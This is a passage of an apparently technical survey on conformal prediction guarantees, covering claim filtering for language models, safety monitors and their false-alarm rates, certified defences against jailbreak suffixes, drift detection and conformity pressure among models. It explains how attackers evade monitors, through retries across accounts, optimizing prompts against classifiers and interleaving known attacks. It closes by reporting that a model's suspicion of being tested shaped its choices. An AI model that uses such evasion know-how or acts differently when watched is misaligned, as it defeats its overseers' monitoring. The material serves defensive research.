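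Estimating how likely each joint trajectory is under the two policies would be hard. Kuipers and colleagues avoid this by temporarily adding the switching agents' actions to the prediction target. The probability of a trajectory with its actions is the product of the probabilities of the switching agents' choices, the other agents' choices and the physical movements. Only the first changes with the policy, so the other two cancel in the ratio of the probabilities under the two policies. The weight is then the product of the known ratios π*/πᵇ over the steps, with no estimation error. Once the region is complete, they drop the actions from it.

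The other obstacle is that the threshold depends on the weight of each candidate trajectory. COPP tries a grid of candidates, but 12 positions in the plane for each of three agents make 72 numbers, too many dimensions for a grid to cover. MA-COPP simulates trajectories with a learned model to search for the largest weight in the region, then uses that weight for every trajectory there. A larger weight puts more mass on the infinite score and can only raise the threshold, so the resulting region contains the exact one. If the search misses the true maximum, the region may be too small, so the guarantee depends on the search even though the weights are exact.

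Kuipers and colleagues tested this with a 95% coverage target on three simulated agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. One agent's new policy made it more likely to move down. Coverage fell by up to 20 percentage points with ordinary conformal prediction. MA-COPP's coverage stayed at the target until the added probability of moving down reached 0.2, then fell somewhat below it because the search underestimated the largest weight. Up to 6.6% of its prediction regions were infinite.

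In a simulated race between three cars, the recorded policy took a random action 20% of the time and the new policy up to 70% of the time. With the largest policy change, ordinary prediction regions covered 93.0% of the outcomes over four time steps. MA-COPP covered 95.5%, with a threshold about 10% higher. Kuipers and colleagues say that for still larger changes the weights can grow so quickly that the guarantee becomes trivial.

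The method assumes that other agents respond to what they see the car do, and would respond the same way whichever policy produced the action. This could fail if pedestrians learn over several weeks that the new cars always brake, and begin to step out in front of them. The need for overlap also limits which policies an engineer can evaluate. A car that has always kept at least two metres from pedestrians provides no data on how they react when it passes at one metre. Recordings would include those reactions only if the old policy had occasionally let the car pass that close, which the engineer may have wanted to avoid.

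## How are these guarantees used to filter and monitor language model outputs?

A conformal classifier tests every possible label against a threshold. Researchers can't test every possible output of a language model this way, because it could write endlessly many texts and word the same correct answer in many ways. They instead calibrate a setting that controls how cautious the system is. Depending on the method, this setting is the level of doubt at which the system deletes a claim, the number of answers it samples, the confidence required before it answers, or the score at which a monitor blocks a text.

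### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which deletes claims from an answer so that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains.

1. Collect the model's answers to n calibration questions and use a language model to split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a score that is high when the claim is doubtful. In the main experiments, the model answers the same question five more times, and a claim gets a higher score the fewer of these answers contain it.
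3. Label each claim as true or false. For each calibration answer, record the lowest score of any false claim, or infinity if there is none.
4. Sort these n values and take the j-th smallest as the threshold, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim whose score is at or above the threshold, and merge the remaining claims into a text.

A false claim survives in the new answer only if the lowest score among that answer's false claims is below the threshold. By the usual rank argument, this happens with probability at most j/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 10th smallest value, and a false claim would survive in nine of the calibration answers.

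Deleting claims plays the same role as adding labels to a prediction set. The statement that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky is correct if he was born anywhere in the state, so it is consistent with more possible birthplaces than a statement that names the farm. An empty answer is consistent with every possibility, so it always counts as free of false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets themselves, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. In the first dataset, short biographies, only about a quarter of the answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. It reduced one biography of a Romanian activist to his occupation, region of origin and dates. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers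 without false claims by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting only a tenth of the claims.

These figures come from very small samples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of answers without false claims had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, so filtering could remove a correct warning from a medical answer and the result would still count as a success.

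### Keeping more of the text

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested the method on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a single threshold, coverage varied with how many people read the subject's Wikipedia article, and errors remained after filtering more often in biographies of obscure people.

To fix this, they let the threshold depend on features of the question. They fit it to the calibration answers by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile as a weighted sum of the features. The fit also includes the new answer, whose score is unknown, so they try every possible value for it. If the features record which groups a question belongs to, the guarantee holds within each group, even when groups overlap. The resulting filter deletes more from biographies of obscure people and less from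 those of famous ones.

The filter also deletes many true claims, because the scores only roughly predict which claims are false. On medical questions with a 90% target, the frequency score kept 24% of claims on average. Cherian and colleagues kept 39% by combining four scores, with weights trained on separate data to maximize the number of claims that survive calibration.

A further version lets the target vary between answers. It is designed to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports the probability that the remaining text has no unsupported claim. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and within each narrow band of probabilities they matched the measured rates of answers with no unsupported claim. But the user no longer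 chooses the probability, as with the motion planner that adjusts its confidence level to keep a robot moving. A probability of 50% may be too low for medical advice to be of much use to a patient.

In the biography experiment, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer in their main results because the scores were only weakly related to the truth.

### Steps that depend on each other

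Deleting one step of a mathematical proof can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to this kind of reasoning by arranging the claims in a graph of their dependencies. If the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes every claim that depends on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the guarantee assumes the true dependencies are known, and in practice they may not be.

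Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that filters using hand-designed scores remove up to 60% of true claims when the factuality target is above 90%. They train a better score by replacing each yes-or-no decision in the filter with a smooth function, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in the score affects the number of true claims kept. They return to the exact filter for the final calibration, which preserves the guarantee.

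On 202 competition problems, with an average of 7.3 claims per solution, the trained score kept 1.76 claims at a 97% target, 141% more than the 0.73 kept by the hand-designed score. The trained score still removed most claims, even though 81% of the original solutions contained no errors. At targets of 98% and 99%, it removed all of them. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to having too few calibration solutions with errors.

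One solution with 12 correct claims relied on Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely used when it solved the problem again. The frequency score therefore rejected all 12 claims. The trained score kept nine, largely because of each claim's position in the chain and its connections to other claims. These features carry little information about a claim's content, and Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the score may fail on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

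### Sampling until an answer is acceptable

A system can also return several complete answers, with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) calibrates one rule for when to stop sampling answers and another for rejecting poor ones. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) adds the option to abstain when the target cannot be met.

1. For each number of samples s up to a maximum M, count the calibration questions for which none of the first s answers is acceptable. Use the binomial distribution to turn this count into an upper confidence limit on the true failure rate.
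2. Choose the smallest s whose limit is at most α. If even M samples are not enough, decline to give a guarantee at this level.
3. Keep the calibration questions that have an acceptable answer among their s samples. On these, use conformal risk control to find a threshold for deleting uncertain answers, so that the filter removes every acceptable answer for at most a share β of questions.

The total failure rate is then at most α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% when α = 5% and β = 10%. On trivia questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, filtering at these levels gave a measured failure rate of 13.2%. It reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5, so users still have to find the acceptable answer among five or six.

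Wang and colleagues state that the combined limit holds with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set used. This seems too strong, because conformal risk control, unlike the first stage, limits only the average risk over calibration sets. The measured rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points over repeated splits, which suggests that it exceeded 14.5% on some splits.

Calibration has to include the questions the model cannot answer. An earlier method left them out, and its failure rate exceeded 6% in one test with a target of 3%. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, calculate the lowest error rate that any threshold can guarantee when the samples are fixed. If eight of 99 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their samples, that rate is 8/100, or 8%. Their method scores answers partly by how much the question changes the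 model's predictions at each internal layer. It balanced errors and set size better than scores based only on the output, especially when the calibration and test questions came from different fields. They do not claim that it restores the guarantee when the fields differ.

### When is certification possible?

For tasks that need a single output, such as extracting names from a document, a system can withhold outputs with low confidence scores. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies when withholding them can keep the average error among the released outputs below a target α. This guarantee is stronger than an ordinary conformal one because it holds for the outputs the system chooses to release.

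The number of outputs that the system must withhold has a simple lower limit. Let μ be the model's average error on all inputs, where each error lies between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of inputs it answers. The released outputs contribute at most αp to the overall error, and the withheld ones at most 1 − p. Therefore μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, which gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24% when it extracted names from news articles. To reach a 10% target, it must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, however much calibration data is available. On a set of open questions where smaller models had an average error of 80%, the minimum was 78%. A system can withhold this little only if its confidence score ranks outputs almost perfectly. In these experiments, scores based on word probabilities were often barely better than chance. The best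 general score, agreement between repeated answers, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time on open questions and less often on most other tasks.

Kotte certifies a threshold by starting with the strictest one and loosening it step by step, stopping when an upper confidence limit on the error among released calibration outputs exceeds the target α. The simplest limit adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the average error on m released outputs, where δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate. With α = 10% and δ = 0.1, this limit requires at least 150 released outputs, even if none contains an error. Kotte also tests a limit that uses the observed variance and a betting-based limit that works like the martingale test for drift.

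The experiments covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with error targets up to 20%. The three limits certified 51, 72 and 80 of them, and none of the certified combinations exceeded its target in the main test. The 80 included 72 of the 88 combinations with the least variable errors, but only eight of the other 628. Kotte also tried error targets up to 40%, but even then the best method certified only 28% of the combinations for extracting names and 13% for open questions. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. A more accurate model has a lower μ, which directly reduces how much abstention is needed.

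The certificates often failed when calibration and deployment used different datasets. The fixed threshold missed its 10% target in 14 of 16 such tests, all of which had an average error of at least 40%. Adaptive conformal inference also failed in 14 tests at every step size tested. But the update rule printed in the paper is backwards, because it lowers the confidence needed for release after an error and raises it after a success. If the experiments used this rule, they provide little evidence about the adaptive method.

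Kotte's impossibility result, which does not depend on that experiment, concerns systems that learn the true error only for outputs they release. If the data can change arbitrarily, no such system can both release outputs and guarantee at every moment that their error stays below the target, because it must answer some inputs of a new kind to learn whether answering them is safe. A system that also receives labels for withheld outputs avoids this problem. These labels could come from human experts, as in OCPQ. A monitor that received such labels certified nothing in the 16 tests, and so never broke the target, but it released 65% to 97% of outputs on other data where the target was achievable.

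### Filtering while the model writes

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) filters for harm during generation using a guardrail model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe.

1. Let the language model write until it is likely to end a sentence or line, and treat the new passage as one claim.
2. Score the whole text so far with the guardrail model. If it does not look safe by a chosen margin, delete the latest claim and let the language model write it again.
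3. If the model gets stuck, disturb its internal state slightly to obtain different continuations.

To certify a margin, the developer runs this process on calibration prompts and averages the guardrail's unsafe probability over the finished outputs. The developer then uses this average to calculate an upper confidence limit on the true average. For example, an average of 5% over 500 prompts gives a limit of about 7.5% with 95% confidence. To certify several margins together, the developer divides the permitted chance of error among them. The theorem's proof covers only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of an individual output.

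Kang and colleagues tested two Llama models on harmful requests with appended strings of characters optimized to overcome the models' refusals. All the tested margins kept the average risk below the 10% limit. The fastest version took less than 5 seconds to generate an answer to each prompt. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

Another theorem in the paper, which does not hold in general, states that the method produces safe texts in the same proportions as the original model would if it discarded every unsafe text and started again. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two harmless openings, and half the continuations of the first are unsafe while all those of the second are safe. Discarding whole texts would leave the first opening in a third of the results, but the method rewrites only the latest claim, which leaves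 that opening in half of them. The error does not affect the limit on risk, because the developer measures risk on actual outputs.

### Labels made by another model

C-SafeGen uses the guardrail's own score as the loss, so it needs no human labels. The certificate therefore limits how unsafe the outputs are as measured by the guardrail. If the guardrail does not detect some kind of harm, the filter passes outputs containing it and the certificate counts them as safe.

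Other methods have a milder version of this problem. In the main tests of SAFER, an answer is acceptable if a program rates it as similar enough to a reference answer. In their medical experiment, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. The same model had generated the answers being tested, and language models had generated many of the reference answers. The 90% guarantee therefore means that, in 90% of cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo labels none of the claims left in its own answer as unsupported.

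A guarantee about the truth has to allow for the judge's mistakes. If the judge finds a false claim in at most 10% of filtered answers and misses one in another 5%, up to 15% of filtered answers contain a false claim. The developer should measure the judge's misses on filtered answers, because the filter keeps claims that a language model rates highly, and a similar model used as the judge may accept the same false ones. If people check 300 randomly chosen answers that passed both the filter and the judge and find no false claims, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such answers contain one.

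*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) aims to guarantee that an interval contains the human rating of a text with a chosen probability. Three language models rate the text, and conformal prediction turns each rating into an interval. The method then takes a weighted average of the intervals and adjusts it on a separate set of human-rated texts. A wide final interval shows that the machine ratings are uncertain. Liu tested nine ways of building the intervals with a 90% target, and some often covered less than 85% of the human ratings, averaged over 30 random splits. A correct split conformal procedure should not fall that far short on random splits, so these versions probably break one of the conditions of the proof.

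### Rare harms and false alarms

If an output's harm score reaches a threshold, many monitors block it or send it to a human reviewer without editing it. To limit missed harms to 5%, a developer can calibrate the threshold on harmful examples alone. With 99 examples, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and a new harmful output from the same source scores below it with probability at most 5%. This calibration does not limit false alarms, which depend on how harmless outputs score.

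Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. The expected numbers are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful outputs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless outputs | 19,998 | 979,902 |

Fewer than 0.5% of the alarms are real. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would need about 335 hours to find the 95 harmful outputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless outputs. The developer can reach this rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more than 5% of harmful outputs unless its scores separate them from harmless ones extremely well.

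A second monitor can reduce the reviewers' work by checking the outputs that the first one flags. If it also misses 5% of the harmful outputs it receives and raises false alarms on 2% of the harmless ones, about 400 false alarms and 90 real ones remain. The share of real alarms rises to 18%, but the number of missed harmful outputs doubles to about ten. The second monitor must be calibrated on outputs that the first one flagged, because harmless texts that look suspicious are harder to clear.

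Conformal risk control can also limit the share of all outputs that are both harmful and passed by the monitor. Only 0.01% of outputs are harmful here, so a 1% limit would hold even without a monitor, which makes it worthless. Even if nine of 1,000 calibration outputs were harmful, the procedure would set the monitor to pass everything.

To allow only five missed harms per million outputs, the limit would have to be 0.0005%, which requires at least 199,999 labelled outputs, about 20 of them harmful. Calibrating on harmful examples alone requires about as many harmful examples, at least 19, but no harmless ones. For 95% confidence in the particular threshold chosen, at least 59 harmful examples are needed.

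The harmful examples also have to be exchangeable with the harmful outputs that the service will produce. Finding 59 such examples in ordinary traffic would mean reviewing about 590,000 outputs. If the developer writes or generates the examples instead, the 5% limit applies to harmful outputs of that kind, and those the service produces may look different.

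## Do a monitor's guarantees survive jailbreaks and other deliberate pressure?

A monitor's guaranteed miss rate of 5% holds only for harmful prompts that are exchangeable with the calibration examples. Attackers try to find prompts that don't meet this condition. People keep inventing new kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do something it would normally refuse.

### Why defences for images do not carry over

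Robust guarantees for images cover every altered version within a small distance of the original. This limit suits an attacker who wants the picture to look unchanged. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get past a language model's safeguards has no reason to hide the changes from human readers. They can add a passage longer than the request or reword it completely. A distance large enough to cover such changes would also cover many harmless texts, and the monitor would have to block those too.

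Robust coverage also requires the clean input to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but attackers can choose the requests that a monitor handles worst. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful prompt except those about one topic, which make up 1% of harmful prompts. Its average miss rate is only 1%, but an attacker who asks only about that topic gets through every time.

### Certificates for added tokens

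A guarantee is possible if the attacker can only add a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The method can handle an attacker who appends up to d tokens.

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
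3. Block the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker appended d tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original prompt, so the attack fails whenever the filter recognizes the original as harmful, whatever tokens were added. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which developers can measure without running any attack. On a public collection of such prompts, that accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller model trained for the task. With up to 20 tokens to erase, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts, respectively.

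Erase-and-check searches every text that the attacker could have started from. For images, this set is a ball around the received image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues note that text is different. Only deleting tokens can undo an insertion, so a defender against insertions has to consider deletions, and vice versa.

The search soon takes too much computation. Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, and the attacker may have added up to 20 of them. The monitor must check 21 versions of the prompt if the additions are all at the end, 611 if they form one block anywhere, and about 620 billion if they can be scattered. Extra checks also cause more false alarms, since mistakenly labelling one version harmful is enough to block the prompt. Kumar and colleagues offer faster methods that check only some of the deletions, but these have no guarantee.

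The certificate does not cover paraphrases, translations or other attacks that replace the original words. It also does not cover harmful prompts that the filter fails to recognize even when they are unaltered. With Llama 2 as the filter, an attacker can look for requests like the 8% that it misses.

### What retries do to a miss rate

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a monitor, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep this chance below 5%, the miss rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Even an ordinary marginal guarantee at that level requires about 1,950 harmful calibration examples.

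Real attempts are not independent. Similar prompts tend to fail together, which helps the defender. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more than 1% of the time on later attempts. The conformal guarantee does not cover those attempts, because prompts adapted to the monitor's answers are not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

A defender can also learn more from a series of prompts than from each prompt alone, because failed attempts trigger alarms. At a 1% miss rate, the attacker triggers 99 alarms on average before the first success. If the service closes an account after three alarms, the attacker's chance of success is about 3% per account, although with 34 accounts it is back to about 64%.

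### Noticing an unfamiliar kind of attack

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known source, meaning a particular attack method used against a particular model. The developer has examples from several sources and wants an alarm only when the stream matches none of them. A switch from one known source to another should not trigger the alarm.

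1. For each prompt, record the language model's internal activations before it answers.
2. For each known source, score how far these activations lie from that source's typical ones. Let p be the share of scores that are at least as high, among the source's calibration prompts and the new prompt together.
3. Average −log p over the last ten prompts. This average measures the evidence against the source.
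4. Take the smallest average over all known sources. Raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The last step needs the minimum because prompts from one known source look odd when compared with the others, so a rule that reacted to any mismatch would raise alarms constantly.

The usual rank argument guarantees that p is valid for a single new prompt from a known source. Qian and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for the whole procedure, but it also requires the prompts to be independent draws from one source. With 100 calibration prompts per source and a threshold 2 units above the average evidence, the limit is 1.6% at any given moment, which guarantees nothing over a stream of 1,000 prompts. They acknowledge that the theorem does not ensure a chosen false alarm rate, because they set the threshold on validation data.

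A second theorem guarantees that detection becomes almost certain as the window grows, provided the new source differs enough from every known one. Suppose there are ten known sources with 100 calibration prompts each, and the average evidence against each one is 1 unit above the threshold. The theorem then guarantees 90% detection with a window of about 61 prompts, but the experiments used a window of ten.

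In tests, the detector was better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting changes. Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and treated each method in turn as unknown. To test detection, they changed the source of the prompts halfway through a stream of 1,000. The detector caught 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source, and a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream caught 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Detection rates closely tracked the new method's distance from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods.

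They also replayed recorded streams through two existing guardrails, which blocked 39.7% and 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. After a detector raised an alarm, the combined system escalated every later prompt in the stream. This raised the block rates to 47.1% and 37.4% with the ten-prompt detector, and to 49.7% and 40.0% with the cumulative one. Each 100 additional escalations stopped between five and eight attacks, assuming that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

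The streams contained only attack prompts, so a real service would first have to separate them from ordinary traffic. An attacker can also interrupt a new attack with known ones, which made detection noticeably worse in another test.

### Recalibrating a safety classifier after an alarm

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied what happens when a monitor detects a change and then tries to correct its threshold. The tests used four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts and then 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. The monitor compared the distribution of recent classifier scores with that of earlier ones.

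The monitor detected the change correctly in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With the shorter of two windows, which held 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. In the other 106 runs, the monitor raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream with no change. These measured results carry no guarantee, and the task was fairly easy, since most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless. In a separate test on harmless traffic that mixed several kinds of text, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

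After an alarm, Leong's system applied weighted conformal prediction. To estimate the weights, it trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, the lists of numbers the classifier uses to represent text. For three of the four classifiers, this step failed without warning. The embeddings contained up to 4,096 numbers each, and there were only 300 calibration examples, so the model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example then received the same minimum weight, and equal weights can't correct for the change in prompts. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and the correction raised it to only 19%.

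With the embeddings compressed to 32 numbers, coverage on real jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong calls the correction a heuristic and gives no guarantee for it. One reason is that all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the overlap that weighting requires was missing. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With two labels, a set that contains both always covers the true label but is uninformative, and some of the recovered coverage may come from such sets.

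A more basic weakness of monitoring scores is that a successful attack produces normal ones. Leong streamed 22 prompts optimized to evade one of the classifiers, and the monitor on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers works better if the attacker has targeted only one. Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 prompts that had evaded the targeted classifier. But when the attacker knew both classifiers and optimized against them together, 11 of 20 prompts got a "safe" score from both.

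Monitors can also fail by returning no score. Leong asked reasoning models to rate prompts while limiting how many tokens they could generate. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models produced no valid score in 100 attempts each, because they reached the limit before answering. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, and about 117 on harmful prompts with an attack suffix. A developer who chooses the limit using harmless prompts could therefore lose the scores for attacks, and software that fills in a default score would hide the loss. Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a monitor failure.

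### Monitoring with a few labels

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ, their online algorithm that obtains the true labels of a few random cases, on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial rewrites. A small classifier trained only on ordinary prompts sorted each prompt into one of 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on adversarial ones.

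The setting β controls how strongly OCPQ favours coverage over small sets. With β = 0.75 and 64 possible thresholds, OCPQ's sets contained the true category for 72.1% of adversarial prompts and averaged about three categories. The 72.1% figure treats as misses the roughly 5% of prompts for which OCPQ queried the label. The theorem guarantees only about 48% coverage here.

For a stream of this length, OCPQ cannot guarantee 90% coverage at any setting. Even with β = 1, where the algorithm does not favor small sets, the bound for 32 thresholds is about 75%. That bound reaches 90% only after about 105,000 prompts.

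Skalse and colleagues also ran adaptive conformal inference on the same prompts. It received every label, while OCPQ received about one in 20. At similar coverage, adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets, but Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small given that OCPQ had so much less information.

Skalse and colleagues argue that OCPQ's guarantee covers strong attackers, who may know the classifier, the algorithm and its target. But the attacker must fix all the prompts in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who rewords a prompt after each refusal, a case Skalse and colleagues leave to future research.

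### Social pressure on the model

Coverage can also fail when the question stays the same. Language models often work in groups and read each other's answers, and a model may change a correct answer when all the others disagree. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how this affects a conformal guarantee. They calibrated four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then asked further questions after showing the models a made-up discussion in which all the other participants chose the same wrong answer.

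Coverage fell to 73.9%, below the 90% target. About 20% of the answers moved out of the prediction set and 3% moved in. When the other participants disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

Coverage fell much further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the tenth of questions on which its confidence was just high enough for the set to include the right answer. Coverage on these questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the right answers. Pressure on only the 10% of questions where the system reported the least confidence reduced coverage there from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, which a developer who watches the average could easily overlook.

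Hu and Su also tested a safety rule from earlier work, under which the system acts on its own when the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a human. On questions where pressure turned a right answer into a wrong one, the combined predictor acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. The largest model they tested, which had 32 billion parameters and was the most confident before the pressure began, did so 71.4% of the time.

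Weighted conformal prediction cannot repair this. The questions are the same in calibration and in use, so every weight is 1. Counting the discussion as part of the input would make the weights depend on how likely each discussion is, but the attacker writes the discussion and can change it after the defender has estimated the weights. Li reports that weighting failed similarly for network traffic. It did not restore coverage against features that an intruder controls, and it became unstable when the changes were large.

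Calibrating under the same pressure restores average coverage to 90%, because the examples are exchangeable again. But the defender has to know which questions the attacker will target, and the average prediction set grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. The system then acts without a human on only 3.6% of questions. With the original threshold, it does so on 9.2% under pressure and 44.6% without it.

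Li's defence for network traffic computes the score only from features the intruder cannot influence. Another repair could follow the same approach, building the prediction set from the answer a model gives before it reads other models' answers. Pressure from other models could not change this set, and the ordinary guarantee would hold for questions that arrive naturally. However, the system would lose the benefit of good advice, and an attacker who can choose the questions could still pick difficult ones. The separation would also have to be thorough, because in Li's experiments a small loss of coverage remained when the score used features computed from those the intruder controls.

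Pressure affected some models much more than others. With separate thresholds for each model, Gemma-9B stayed at 90% coverage while Qwen-7B fell to 61%, although both had been about equally confident when answering alone. Hu and Su recommend measuring in advance how often a model changes its answer under pressure, a rate that predicted the loss of coverage much better than the model's accuracy or confidence did. They have not demonstrated the attack on a complete deployed system or on safety questions, and they leave a practical defence as an open problem.

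A similar problem arises during calibration if the model suspects it is being tested, because a miss rate measured under test conditions may not hold in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit found signs of this suspicion shaping a choice in 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2.
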